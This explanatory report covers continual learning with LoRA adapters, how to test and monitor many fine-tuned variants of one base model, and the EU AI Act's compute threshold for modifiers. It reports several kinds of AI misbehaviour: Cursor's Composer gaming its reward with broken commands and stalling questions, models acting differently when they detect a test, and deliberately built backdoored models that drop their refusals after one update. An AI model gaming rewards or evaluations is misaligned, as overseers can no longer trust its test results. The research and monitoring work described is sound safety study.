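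Composer also learned to earn reward without doing the work. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid penalties by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed this by monitoring how often the model made edits, and changed the reward.

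Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated environment, because users notice when the work is missing. That is a fair point about broken commands, but it is less reassuring when the user is satisfied and someone else is harmed, as when a programmer accepts code that exposes customers' data.

### Updates every few seconds

Baseten's researchers have sketched a much shorter cycle. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2025), in *Write small, learn forever*, start from a fact about ordinary training. When one token passes through a matrix, the adjustment that would reduce the error fastest is

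$$G = \delta x^{\top},$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers going in and $\delta$ records how the error depends on each number coming out. This product has rank 1, so a rank-1 adapter loses little on a single step, and an engineer could merge such an adapter into the model, start a fresh one and carry on.

Each step is limited to rank 1, but the total change is not, because ranks add up when adapters merge. A series of 4,096 merges could produce any change to a 4096 by 4096 matrix, and at one merge every ten seconds it would take less than 12 hours.

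O'Neill and colleagues expect the total to grow richer roughly in proportion to the number of merges, provided the updates overlap little. Their condition is too weak. Take the updates

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Two rank-1 updates can respond to entirely different inputs and still add up to a rank-1 change, because both push the output in the same direction. For the rank to grow, the updates have to vary in their effects as well as in the inputs they respond to. A company that always trains towards one goal may therefore accumulate a simpler change than you would expect from the number of merges.

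In the production system O'Neill and colleagues imagine, the adapter stays attached at first, so a user's correction affects replies almost immediately. Every few seconds, or when traffic dips, a spare copy of the model merges the latest update, passes a brief automatic check and takes over the traffic. No person approves a version, but the system stores the most recent updates so an engineer can reverse them. They report no measurements of such a system in use.

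O'Neill and colleagues also list problems with merging. Training software stores running averages of past adjustments, which push the new adapter in the old direction again after a merge. Merging into weights in a coarse number format brings back the rounding problem, and may require storing the changes separately in a finer format. And a provider that keeps merging one customer's updates into the base can no longer share that base with others, so the arrangement fails the frozen base test too. O'Neill and colleagues are no longer sure that LoRA is the right approach to continual learning. They think it would suit a narrow and stable task, such as writing clinical notes.

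### An adapter for each document

Sakana AI, the company behind the evolved merges, can produce an adapter in under a second. Its method, Doc-to-LoRA, uses a separate neural network with 309 million weights that takes a document as input and outputs the weights of a LoRA adapter for a frozen model. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion weights, as the frozen model.

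The usual way to move a document into weights is to have the model answer questions with the document in its context, then train an adapter until the model gives the same answers without the document. This takes a separate training run for every document. Charakorn and colleagues trained their generator on a large collection of documents and questions to predict the adapter that would make the model answer this way. For a long text, the generator produces a rank-8 adapter for each stretch of up to 8,000 tokens and joins them side by side, so a 32,000-token document gets an adapter of rank 32.

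The table shows results on questions that require combining facts from several passages. A score of 100% would match the base model with the document in its input.

| Method | Relative score | Time to make the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the actual test question | 90.1% | 40 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 85.7% | 0.2 seconds |
| Training on 25 generated questions | 74.5% | 465 seconds |
| Training on 5 generated questions | 70.4% | 73 seconds |

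The top row is an upper limit rather than a usable method, since nobody knows a customer's question in advance. Ordinary training would probably outperform Doc-to-LoRA with far more generated questions, but it would take many minutes per document.

Later generators are larger. *Internalizer* (2026) writes adapters for a DeepSeek model with 284 billion weights. With these adapters, the model correctly predicts the next token of an unseen document 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than the base model. The paper calls this a basis for further work, not a finished model. The generator in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) does better than earlier ones at answering questions about documents, but worse than a model that has the full text. *Latent Merger* (2026) studies how to merge the adapters that such generators write.

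Charakorn and colleagues suggest that permanent instructions, including safety instructions, are prime candidates for this treatment. That seems premature, because their experiments measure answers to questions about documents. Losing a seventh of the performance could be serious if the text were a rule against giving out customers' addresses. The researchers also suspect that the generator may have learned to assume that every later question is about the document, which would be a problem for a shop that gets emails on many subjects.

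Nobody approves each adapter, so any new document can produce a new variant. But no adapter starts from the previous one. If the shop deletes an adapter, the base model is back as it was, and the same document will produce essentially the same adapter tomorrow. Testers could therefore examine the generator on a wide range of documents, much as they test a fixed model on many prompts. Doc-to-LoRA has a shorter interval between versions than Cursor's Tab, but it is less like continual learning because its changes do not build up from one version to the next. A short interval is a problem for testers mainly when changes accumulate.

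### How tests expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, as its example. Developers currently train, freeze, evaluate and then deploy a model, so the evaluators' findings hold until the next release. CodeBot passes its tests, which include refusing to write malware, and then keeps learning from its users.

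CodeBot could change in three ways over the following six months. It could become better at exploiting software weaknesses because security researchers discuss them with it. It could gradually learn to refuse less, because users push back when it refuses, most of them with good reasons, and it is trained on their satisfaction. Or it could learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and become more cautious when answering them. In each case, the test report would no longer describe the current model, even though nobody had attacked the system.

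The last possibility has some support from practice. On the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said the model can sometimes tell whether its environment is real or simulated, and that it behaves differently when it does. His example concerned tricks for earning reward in training rather than safety tests, but both involve the same ability.

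According to the essay, published in January 2026, continual learning at scale has not reached frontier models and is probably still some way off. Cursor's products fall between its two cases. Each Composer version is fixed and tested, as in the traditional sequence, but the test results stay current for about five hours. That is long enough for automated test suites but not for slow investigations by people. A two-week expert evaluation would describe a version about 67 releases old by the time it finished.

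The obvious answer is to test continuously, but the essay points out that a model learning from every conversation also learns from the tests, and may become good at passing them. A provider could leave test conversations out of the training data, but it would have to be sure of identifying them all.

The initiative proposes four other responses: limits on how far a model may drift from its tested state, logs of what it learned, continuous certification by regulators, and a design that separates stable parts, which hold the safety behaviour, from parts that learn. A frozen base with a learning adapter resembles that design but doesn't keep the safety behaviour stable, because the adapter affects every reply. In Guan's experiments, LoRA training on 100 harmless examples damaged refusals without changing any base weight. Limits on drift have a related weakness, because the distance between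 two sets of weights is a poor guide to the difference in behaviour. Adapters do make the logs easy to keep, because each update is a small file that an investigator can load and examine.

The essay also expresses hope that researchers will learn to check the mechanisms inside the model that produce refusals, which could be quick enough to do after every update. It acknowledges that the tools for tracking these mechanisms as the model learns do not yet exist.

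### What testing cannot show about the next update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of questioning can show a provider in advance whether a model will stay safe as it learns. Two models can give identical replies to every possible input and still react differently to the same training step.

A small example shows how. Suppose a model turns each email into a score by multiplying it first by a matrix $W_1$ and then by $W_2$, and answers the email only if the score is at least 2. The input $(1, 0)$ is a question about delivery, and $(0, 1)$ is a request for another customer's address. Compare models P and Q:

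$$\text{P:}\; W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\; W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{Q:}\; W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\; W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In both models $W_2W_1 = (1 \;\; 1)$, so they score every email alike. Each gives both emails a score of 1 and refuses them. Refusing to discuss deliveries is too strict, so the shop takes one training step to raise the score of $x = (1, 0)$. With a step size of 0.5, this adds $0.5\,(W_1x)^{\top}$ to $W_2$ and $0.5\,W_2^{\top}x^{\top}$ to $W_1$. The new products are

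$$\text{P:}\; W_2W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2.75 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{Q:}\; W_2W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4.25 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both models now answer the delivery question. P still refuses to reveal the address, but Q reveals it. Q's first matrix turns the two emails into the overlapping patterns $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 1)$, so training on one email also changes Q's response to the other.

Bakman and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, such a twin exists for any network, any update data and any forbidden reply. A model with more spare weights can hide more forbidden replies this way. To test whether real language models could behave like Q, the researchers trained models to refuse harmful requests at first but comply after one training step on 32 ordinary examples from the Alpaca collection. The table gives the share of safe replies to AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, for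 the original 3-billion-weight Llama model and the fragile version.

| Data in the single update | Original model | Fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| The same 32 Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 97.5% | 92.3% |

Related versions began to give wrong answers to trivia questions or reveal facts that training was supposed to have removed. In another test, Bakman and colleagues put the hidden behaviour into LoRA adapters and found that the number of secret sequences an adapter could hold rose roughly in line with its rank, from 2 to 16. They also report that the failures persist through hundreds of further updates.

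The researchers built every fragile model on purpose and do not claim that normal training produces them. The original models in the table stayed safe after one update, so the experiment gives little evidence about how often an honest provider's nightly retraining goes wrong. It is more relevant to a shop that downloads a stranger's adapter, tests it thoroughly and then continues its training. A malicious maker could even have included the well-known safety tests in the training data to make sure the adapter would pass.

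The theorem does not rule out the simple defence of testing the updated model before anyone uses it. Cursor's five-hour cycle is long enough for that, but O'Neill's cycle of a few seconds allows a brief check at most, even though each update can fit in a tiny rank-1 adapter.

### The case for learning in use

Some people still want continual learning because a fixed model forgets every correction. In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2026) complains that an hour spent correcting a frozen model is lost. Adding a permanent instruction for each mistake takes up space in the input and can cause new errors. He also argues that a prompt mostly helps a model find an answer it has already learned, so no prompt will work when a person's needs fall outside the training data. His evidence is largely his own experience that current chatbots cannot write like him, even with access to millions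 of words of his work.

Branwen proposes a separate model for each person that trains on that person's messages, documents and corrections as they arrive, and asks questions when unsure. Computing the adjustments takes about twice as much computation as producing a reply, so he estimates that the system costs more than three times as much as ordinary use, and he advises designers to plan for over $1,000 a month. He thinks mixing in perhaps 5% old data largely solves forgetting in big models. He has founded a company to build the system and was still exploring a first prototype in the summer of 2026.

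Each user would approve their own variant, in that they alone would judge its work, and Branwen says no public test could measure what matters. The user's judgment may be enough for drafting essays, but it does little for the people the model deals with on the user's behalf. Few of the businesses in the surveys above seem to need such variants, since most found prompts and retrieval sufficient.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, predicts that learning in the weights will arrive sooner than most people assume. It cites Titans, a Google design with a memory module that updates its own weights while the model reads, and a successor called Hope. The largest experiments it reports with the two complete designs used 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, so the forecast assumes the designs will work at much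 larger scale.

According to the post, providers would also lose the savings they get from batching if each user had separate weights. Its author therefore expects the first uses to be updates shared by many users, or custom models for large companies. Small adapters reduce this problem, since Punica already runs different adapters in one batch, but only if what the model learns fits in an adapter that small.

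The post warns that if such learning becomes standard, much existing safety work will rest on a false assumption. Whether a model refuses a request depends on how it classifies that request, so a model that has learned to classify it differently may no longer refuse. The post suggests limiting what the learning process can change and monitoring models while they run.

As a compromise, one commenter on the post suggests training the model on selected pieces of its own experience and storing the resulting skills in a removable LoRA adapter. The base model's abilities would stay intact, though the commenter is unsure how well this would work. The adapter can be removed cleanly as long as it has never been merged into the base model. An engineer who finds that the furniture model has started discouraging refunds could detach the adapter within seconds.

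But detaching the adapter also discards everything useful it has learned since the last good copy, so the provider needs to keep dated copies too. The provider must also notice the fault first. While attached, the adapter can weaken refusals or spread bad habits like any other. Detaching it doesn't help customers who have already given up their refunds, or fix another shop's adapter that has already trained on its replies.

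## Checking and limiting many variants of one base

A shared base helps the provider notice bad adapters so that it can detach them. Because each customer's change is a separate file, the provider can keep a complete list of the variants it runs. It can send the same 2,000 awkward emails to the base and to every variant. Everything else is identical, so any consistent difference in the replies must come from the adapter or its settings. If a message looks suspicious, the software can also leave out $BAx$ for that message and return the base model's answer. A fingerprint or hardware check of the base file doesn't help with any of this unless it also covers the adapter.

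### Testing a sample and testing everything

A provider short of time might test some of its adapters and assume the rest are similar. Suppose 1 variant in 1,000 gives the kind of dangerous replies that the fine-tuning experiments produced. A variant picked at random is then harmless with probability 0.999, and the chance that 500 of them are all harmless is

$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61.$$

If one in 1,000 variants is harmful, testers who check 500 at random would find no harmful variant 61% of the time. They would need to test about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. These figures assume many thousands of variants. If the provider has exactly 1,000 and one is harmful, testing 500 misses it half the time.

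Catching one harmful variant also leaves the others in use. If 10 of a provider's 10,000 variants are harmful, a random sample of 500 contains an average of 0.5 harmful variants. Sampling is better for estimating how common harmful variants are than for finding them. After 500 clean results, the provider can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.6% of its variants are harmful, which could still be 60 of the 10,000.

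To find individual harmful variants, the provider has to check all of them. Sending 2,000 emails to each of 1,000 variants produces two million replies. At 300 tokens each, and at the 1,044 tokens per second that Punica reached with a 7-billion-weight model, this takes about 160 hours of computing. That is practical to do once, but a provider that retrains every adapter nightly would need about seven dedicated machines. It would also need a language model to grade the replies, because staff could not read them all. Testing every pair of 1,000 adapters would take about a billion replies, so a service that lets users combine adapters should block any combination nobody has tested.

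Even a complete round of testing finds only the behavior that the 2,000 emails trigger, and Domingues's results show how much a fixed set of questions can miss. Two methods from 2025 depend less on the choice of questions because they look for the change inside the model.

### Reading the weight difference

Subtracting the base from a fine-tuned model leaves only what training changed. For the refund adapter, that change is a single piece linking the second number of the input to the refund score, so an inspector could read it without running the model. In a real model, the change is a sum of many such pieces, and nobody knows in advance what the numbers stand for. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) therefore studies the pieces while the model is in use.

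The method sorts the pieces by strength and takes the 20 strongest from each of the two matrices in every layer whose outputs feed directly into the numbers that pass from layer to layer. A rank-16 adapter changes any matrix by at most 16 pieces, so 20 cover the whole change. But if an adapter alters only other matrices, the difference in these two is zero, and a provider would have to extend the check to every matrix its adapters change.

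Next, the method runs ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and measures how closely the model's internal numbers line up with each piece's output direction. It records the lowest and highest values for each piece. It then flags any message that falls outside this range and widens the range to include it. A repeat of the same message may therefore pass, so someone has to act on the first flag.

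If $n$ ordinary messages arrive in random order, the last one sets a new maximum for a given direction with probability $1/n$, and a new minimum with the same probability. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has $t = 2 \times 20 \times 32 = 1{,}280$, so that chance is at most about 0.26% after a million messages and 26% after 10,000. The furniture shop gets 10,000 emails a month, too few to set the ranges, but the provider could set them by running general conversations through the shop's variant.

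Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model drop its refusals. For eight of the nine kinds of backdoored model, it flagged at least 93% of the replies that involved a trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. For the ninth, a LoRA model, it flagged 67%, a result that the paper's summary range of 93% to 100% leaves out. Zhong and Raghunathan think the trigger words were already common in the conversations that set the normal range, and they got a much better result with different trigger words. They also tested the method on three models that developers had trained to forget a subject, and it flagged 95%, 91% and 36% of the replies to questions about the forgotten material.

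The monitor works best for rare behaviour. If the furniture adapter discourages refunds in every reply, that habit is part of the normal range and will never trigger a flag. An auditor can look for constant habits by reading the conversations at the extremes of each range. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for three public models using a million conversations, with GPT-5.1 summarising the ten highest and ten lowest for each direction. They found 26 directions related to emoji in a Qwen model and only one or two in each of the others. In a separate test of 50 prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two. The audit can find only behaviour that occurs in the conversations.

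A frozen base helps here because the provider always has the right model to subtract from a fine-tune. When Zhong and Raghunathan analysed the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

### Reading the difference in internal numbers

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a narrowly fine-tuned model carries signs of its training even when it reads unrelated text. They ran each base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 pieces of web text, compared their activations (internal numbers) halfway through the layers, and averaged the difference across the texts for each of the first five tokens.

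They used two techniques to interpret this average. One inserts the average into the model's processing of a short prompt and lists the tokens the model then considers likely. The other adds an enlarged copy of the average to the fine-tuned model's internal numbers while the model answers everyday requests, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning added. When asked for a joke with the copy added, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice began writing about high-growth stocks and doubling returns.

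The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, let it put five prompts to both models, and asked it to describe the training. In tests on 33 models whose training they knew, the agent identified the broad aim for 91%, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no internal evidence. Both agents did worse on details. With internal evidence, 30% of the descriptions scored at least 4 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1% without it.

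One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, and the agent identified this without prompting the model. This is only one case, but it is one that checks of training data miss.

Minder and colleagues think the signs appear because every training example shares a subject, so keeping that subject constantly active helps the model predict the training data. When they replaced the relevant part of the model's activations with the base model's, predictions of the training data got worse for all three models tested, while predictions of unrelated text improved for two.

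The method becomes much weaker when the training data is more varied. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the signs considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5. Broad training on general conversation left few signs or none. A customer might mix in general text for an honest reason, such as preventing forgetting, and make its adapter harder to interpret as a result. So finding no signs is much weaker evidence than finding some.

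A positive result does not mean harm either. For the furniture shop, the agent would probably report that the adapter is about sofas and customer service. It usually missed details like the habit of discouraging refunds.

### Screening before testing

Automatic checks are still useful for deciding where people should look. Suppose a screen flags 90% of harmful variants and 1% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 variants, 10 of them harmful, it would flag 9 harmful variants and about 100 harmless ones. Staff could examine these roughly 109 closely and find the 9 harmful variants, while a random sample of 500 would contain only 0.5 harmful variants on average.

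The 90% and 1% are invented. Zhong and Raghunathan measured false alarms per message, and nearly all of Minder's models were deliberately given unusual training, so neither study gives an error rate for ordinary customer adapters. The screen in this example also misses one harmful variant. A sensible provider would screen and test every variant automatically, and have people investigate only those that either method flags.

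### Adapters that keep their safety behaviour

A provider can also try to prevent the damage. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, did this by editing the adapter after training. They assumed that the difference between a chat model and the raw model it came from marks the directions that matter for safety:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}, \qquad C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V \rVert}.$$

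Here $\lVert V \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. Multiplying an adapter's change by $C$ keeps mainly the part that points in the same output directions as $V$. For each layer, the method measures the similarity between the result and the original change, where 1 means they point the same way. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, the method replaces the original change with the result.

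Suppose safety training changed only the second output of the example matrix, and an adapter changes both:

$$V = C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C\,BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The similarity is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the method would discard everything the adapter had learned about the first output, whether it was harmful or useful.

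The table gives results for Llama-2-7b-Chat. GPT-4 graded harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the untuned model scored 1.06. Usefulness is a score out of 10 for general conversation, except in the middle row, where it measures how closely the model's summaries match reference summaries.

| Training data | Harmfulness, LoRA | Harmfulness, Safe LoRA | Usefulness, LoRA | Usefulness, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
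| 100 harmful examples | 4.66 | 1.06 | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and the same 100 harmful examples | 2.63 | 1.30 | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 2.25 | 1.09 | 5.06 | 5.62 |

In the first row, the untuned model scored 6.31 for usefulness, so the edited adapter may have had almost no effect left. The middle row is better evidence, because the untuned model's summaries scored only 34% and most of the improvement from fine-tuning survived. The method edited only about 11% of the layers there. Llama 3 needed edits to about 35%, which lowered usefulness on harmless data by 1.4 points.

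Hsu and colleagues also tried adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data. This worked nearly as well as their method on the 100 harmful examples but left harmfulness at 2.04 with Alpaca. They seem to have added only ten safe examples in each case, against about 50,000 examples in Alpaca, so the results are weak evidence of how well adding more would work.

Later work undermines the assumption behind Safe LoRA. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested it on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on mathematics, on harmful answers, and on a mixture with 20% harmful answers. When they kept only the part of an update along the strongest safety-training directions, harmful updates were more harmful and mathematical updates more useful than when they kept an equally large random part. Removing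 those directions from the mixed update reduced both harmfulness and mathematical skill. Mathematical skill fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are the ones in which a model changes most readily, whether the change is helpful or harmful. This removes the reason to expect Hsu's method to work on a new dataset. It doesn't directly refute the summary experiment, because Hsu's method edits a few selected layers, while Ponkshe's experiments projected the whole update. An edited adapter is also a new variant, so the provider has to test it again for safety and usefulness.

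### Working out a model's parent

To subtract the base, an inspector has to know which model it is. A provider knows this from its records, but someone who downloads a complete merged model usually has to rely on what the uploader says.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, describe a way to check a claimed parent. The method needs the weights of both models and of the model from which the parent itself started. It builds a third model by adding the difference between parent and child to that starting point:

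$$\theta_{\Delta} = \theta_0 + \theta_{\text{parent}} - \theta_{\text{child}}.$$

If a weight is 1.0 in the starting model, 1.4 in the parent and 1.6 in the child, it is 0.8 in the third model. The third model is meant to represent what the child lost or altered, so its answers and the child's together should account for the parent's. The method runs 300 questions through each model five times and turns the answers into lists of numbers. A small network trained on known family relationships then scores how well the lists fit together.

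On language models from Hugging Face, the check accepted 97% of true pairs in a Llama family and 99% in a Qwen family, and wrongly accepted 2% and 1% of unrelated pairs, respectively. These error rates are low enough for testing one claim but not for searching a large collection, since comparing a model with 1,000 unrelated candidates would produce 10 to 20 false parents. The check was less reliable when someone had deleted a large share of the weights, and for image classifiers trained to imitate another model's answers, which inherit that model's behaviour but not its weights.

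A customer that rents a model often can't see its weights. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, infer which model was fine-tuned from which using only the probabilities that the models assign to given texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and a model fine-tuned from the result keeps most of that rise. Suppose the provider trains model F from the base on furniture emails, then model L from F on lighting emails. L's average log-probability per token might be 0.6 higher than the base's on furniture emails and 0.5 higher on lighting emails. Compared with F's, it would be 0.5 higher on lighting emails and the same on furniture emails.

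A true parent should differ from its child on only one subject. The method therefore scores a possible parent by taking the largest gain and subtracting the second-largest gain or the size of the lowest value, whichever is greater. The base scores $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$ as the parent of L, while F scores $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$. L scores $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$ as the parent of F. The method chooses the family tree with the highest total score.

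Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models. The method identified the right parent 74% of the time when it had examples from the training data, and 56% with other examples of the same kind. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time with seven models. When the researchers instead linked the models whose weights were closest, they recovered every family link in every tree. If the base is known, the links also show which model in each pair came first.

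These were favourable conditions, with no missing models, no merges and a complete list of the subjects used in training.

### Hosted and downloaded variants

Who holds the files determines which of these checks anyone can carry out, and what they can do with the result.

| | Provider trains and hosts every adapter | Platform hosts customers' own adapters | People run downloaded weights themselves |
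|---|---|---|---|
| List of variants | Complete | Complete for its own servers | None |
| Training data | Available | Only if customers supply it | Usually unavailable |
| Weight and internal differences | Can check every variant | Can check every variant whose base it knows | Anyone can check published copies |
| Control over training | Yes | No, but it can edit finished adapters | No |
| Switching a variant off | Immediate | Immediate on its own servers | Impossible |

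Only the provider in the first column can meet the third test, a closed set of variants, because it can refuse to launch any adapter that has not passed its checks. It also ends old variants whenever it retires their base. Its difficulty is mostly a weak incentive to check, since each extra check delays a paying customer.

A platform that accepts customers' adapters can screen each one on arrival, because it has to know the base to run the adapter. If a customer uploads a complete merged model, the platform first has to identify the parent, and a lineage check can help. It may not need the exact parent. In a test on models trained to believe false facts, Minder's agent did about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the raw model from before chat training instead of the exact parent. If an adapter fails screening, rejecting it and explaining why is probably better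 than editing it as Hsu and colleagues did, because editing would change a product the customer had already tested. The customer can still take a rejected adapter to another platform.

Once a developer releases a base model's weights, no one can list all its variants. Researchers can examine the published ones, and by July 2025 Hugging Face offered more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama 2's 7-billion-weight version alone. A site like that could automatically check everything it hosts and remove the variants that fail. But it could not reach copies already downloaded or adapters that their makers never uploaded. Only their users can check those, and someone who downloaded an adapter to make deepfakes has no reason to.

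## How regulators decide when a changed model is a new model

Whether a variant is legally a new model determines who has the duty to check it. The European Union has the most explicit rule on this, based on the amount of computation used.

### The European one-third line

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model (or has it developed) and places it on the market under its own name. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

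The Act accepts that fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but does not specify when the person who did it becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this for "downstream modifiers", meaning anyone other than the original provider who changes its model. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, the Commission compares the training compute, or number of operations, of the modification with that of the original model:

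$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations if the original carries systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ otherwise. The Commission generally considers a language model trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations to be general-purpose. These substitute thresholds can be much stricter than the ordinary one. If an original without systemic risk took $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, the ordinary threshold is about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$, while the substitute is about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$, or 50 times lower.

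The Commission chose a relative threshold because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of training data. Training the same model further doesn't change the number of weights, so a modifier crosses the threshold roughly when it uses more than a third as much text as the original developer did. For a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3.1, that would be 5 trillion tokens. The largest training sets in Biderman's experiments were 250 times smaller than that.

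A modifier that crosses the threshold usually has limited duties. It needs to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. But if the base model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier takes on the full set of duties and must notify the Commission. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

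The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls primarily forward-looking. In its published answers to common questions, it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

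The one-third rule does not appear to have changed in 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, mentions no change to it, but dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives the date as 18 July 2025.

### The furniture adapter and the line

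Suppose the base took $10^{25}$ operations to train and the furniture shop's adapter took $10^{20}$. The adapter used

$$\frac{10^{20}}{10^{25}} = 10^{-5},$$

or one hundred-thousandth of the original compute. The line is about 33,000 times higher.

Even $10^{20}$ operations is a high estimate. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so one pass through the shop's million tokens with a 70-billion-weight base would take about $4.2 \times 10^{17}$ operations. If the provider repeated a run of that size every night and regulators added up the operations, the total would cross the threshold after almost 22,000 years.

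This calculation doesn't include the adapter's effect on the model's behaviour, although ten harmful examples removed most of a model's refusals in Qi's experiment. Merging fits the rule even less well because it uses almost no training compute.

The Commission could still decide that a small modification made a significant difference, because the compute figure is only an indication. An adapter that removed a very capable model's refusals might change its systemic risk. But the Commission's answers to common questions present the one-third figure as the specific condition, so a business that reads them would reasonably conclude that its adapter is exempt. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes a hybrid legal test for substantial modifications, with compute as one element.

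Regulators have a reasonable case for counting compute. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities, but a company can estimate it before training starts, and two people doing the calculation will get similar answers. A behavioural rule would need an agreed set of tests and a threshold for each, and it could create a lot of paperwork because customers fine-tune so many models. However, compute is a much better guide to how much a fine-tune can teach a model than to whether it removes a safeguard.

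Of the three tests of "frozen", the one-third line is closest to the first, a frozen base, because small add-ons leave the model legally the same. But it is looser, since a customer could change every weight with full fine-tuning and still stay far below the line.

Other rules in the AI Act depend on a system's purpose. According to Mayer Brown, draft guidance from May 2026 would class a tool that filters and ranks job applicants as high-risk if its scores are the main basis for decisions. The duties for such systems start in December 2027. They could therefore apply to the furniture shop if it used its model to choose staff, even if its adapter had taken almost no compute to train.

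### When the original provider makes the change

The European Commission applies a different rule to the company that built the base model. It treats the model's life as starting with the large pre-training run, the main training that gives the model its general abilities. Any later development by that company or on its behalf, before or after launch, counts as part of the same model. The Commission chose this broad definition partly because techniques such as distillation, rounding and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

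A provider could therefore retrain every weight after launch, and the law would still treat the result as the same model. This definition would fail the frozen base and frozen variant tests, but it has a safety advantage. Because the model never becomes a new one, the provider's duties never lapse. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model carries systemic risk, continuously assess and reduce that risk.

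It therefore matters who modified the model when a customer orders a fine-tune through a provider's service. The Commission wants to decide this case by case and says control over the weights may be an important factor. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office later gave similar answers, saying that duties depend on the level of modification and operational control.

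The furniture shop supplies the emails, but the provider runs the training and keeps both the base model and the adapter. A regulator could reasonably treat the adapter as part of the provider's model, subject to the provider's continuing duties. If the shop instead downloaded an open-weight base model and trained the same adapter on its own computer, it would be a downstream modifier far below the threshold. The shop might have duties as a chatbot operator, but not a model provider's duties for the variant.

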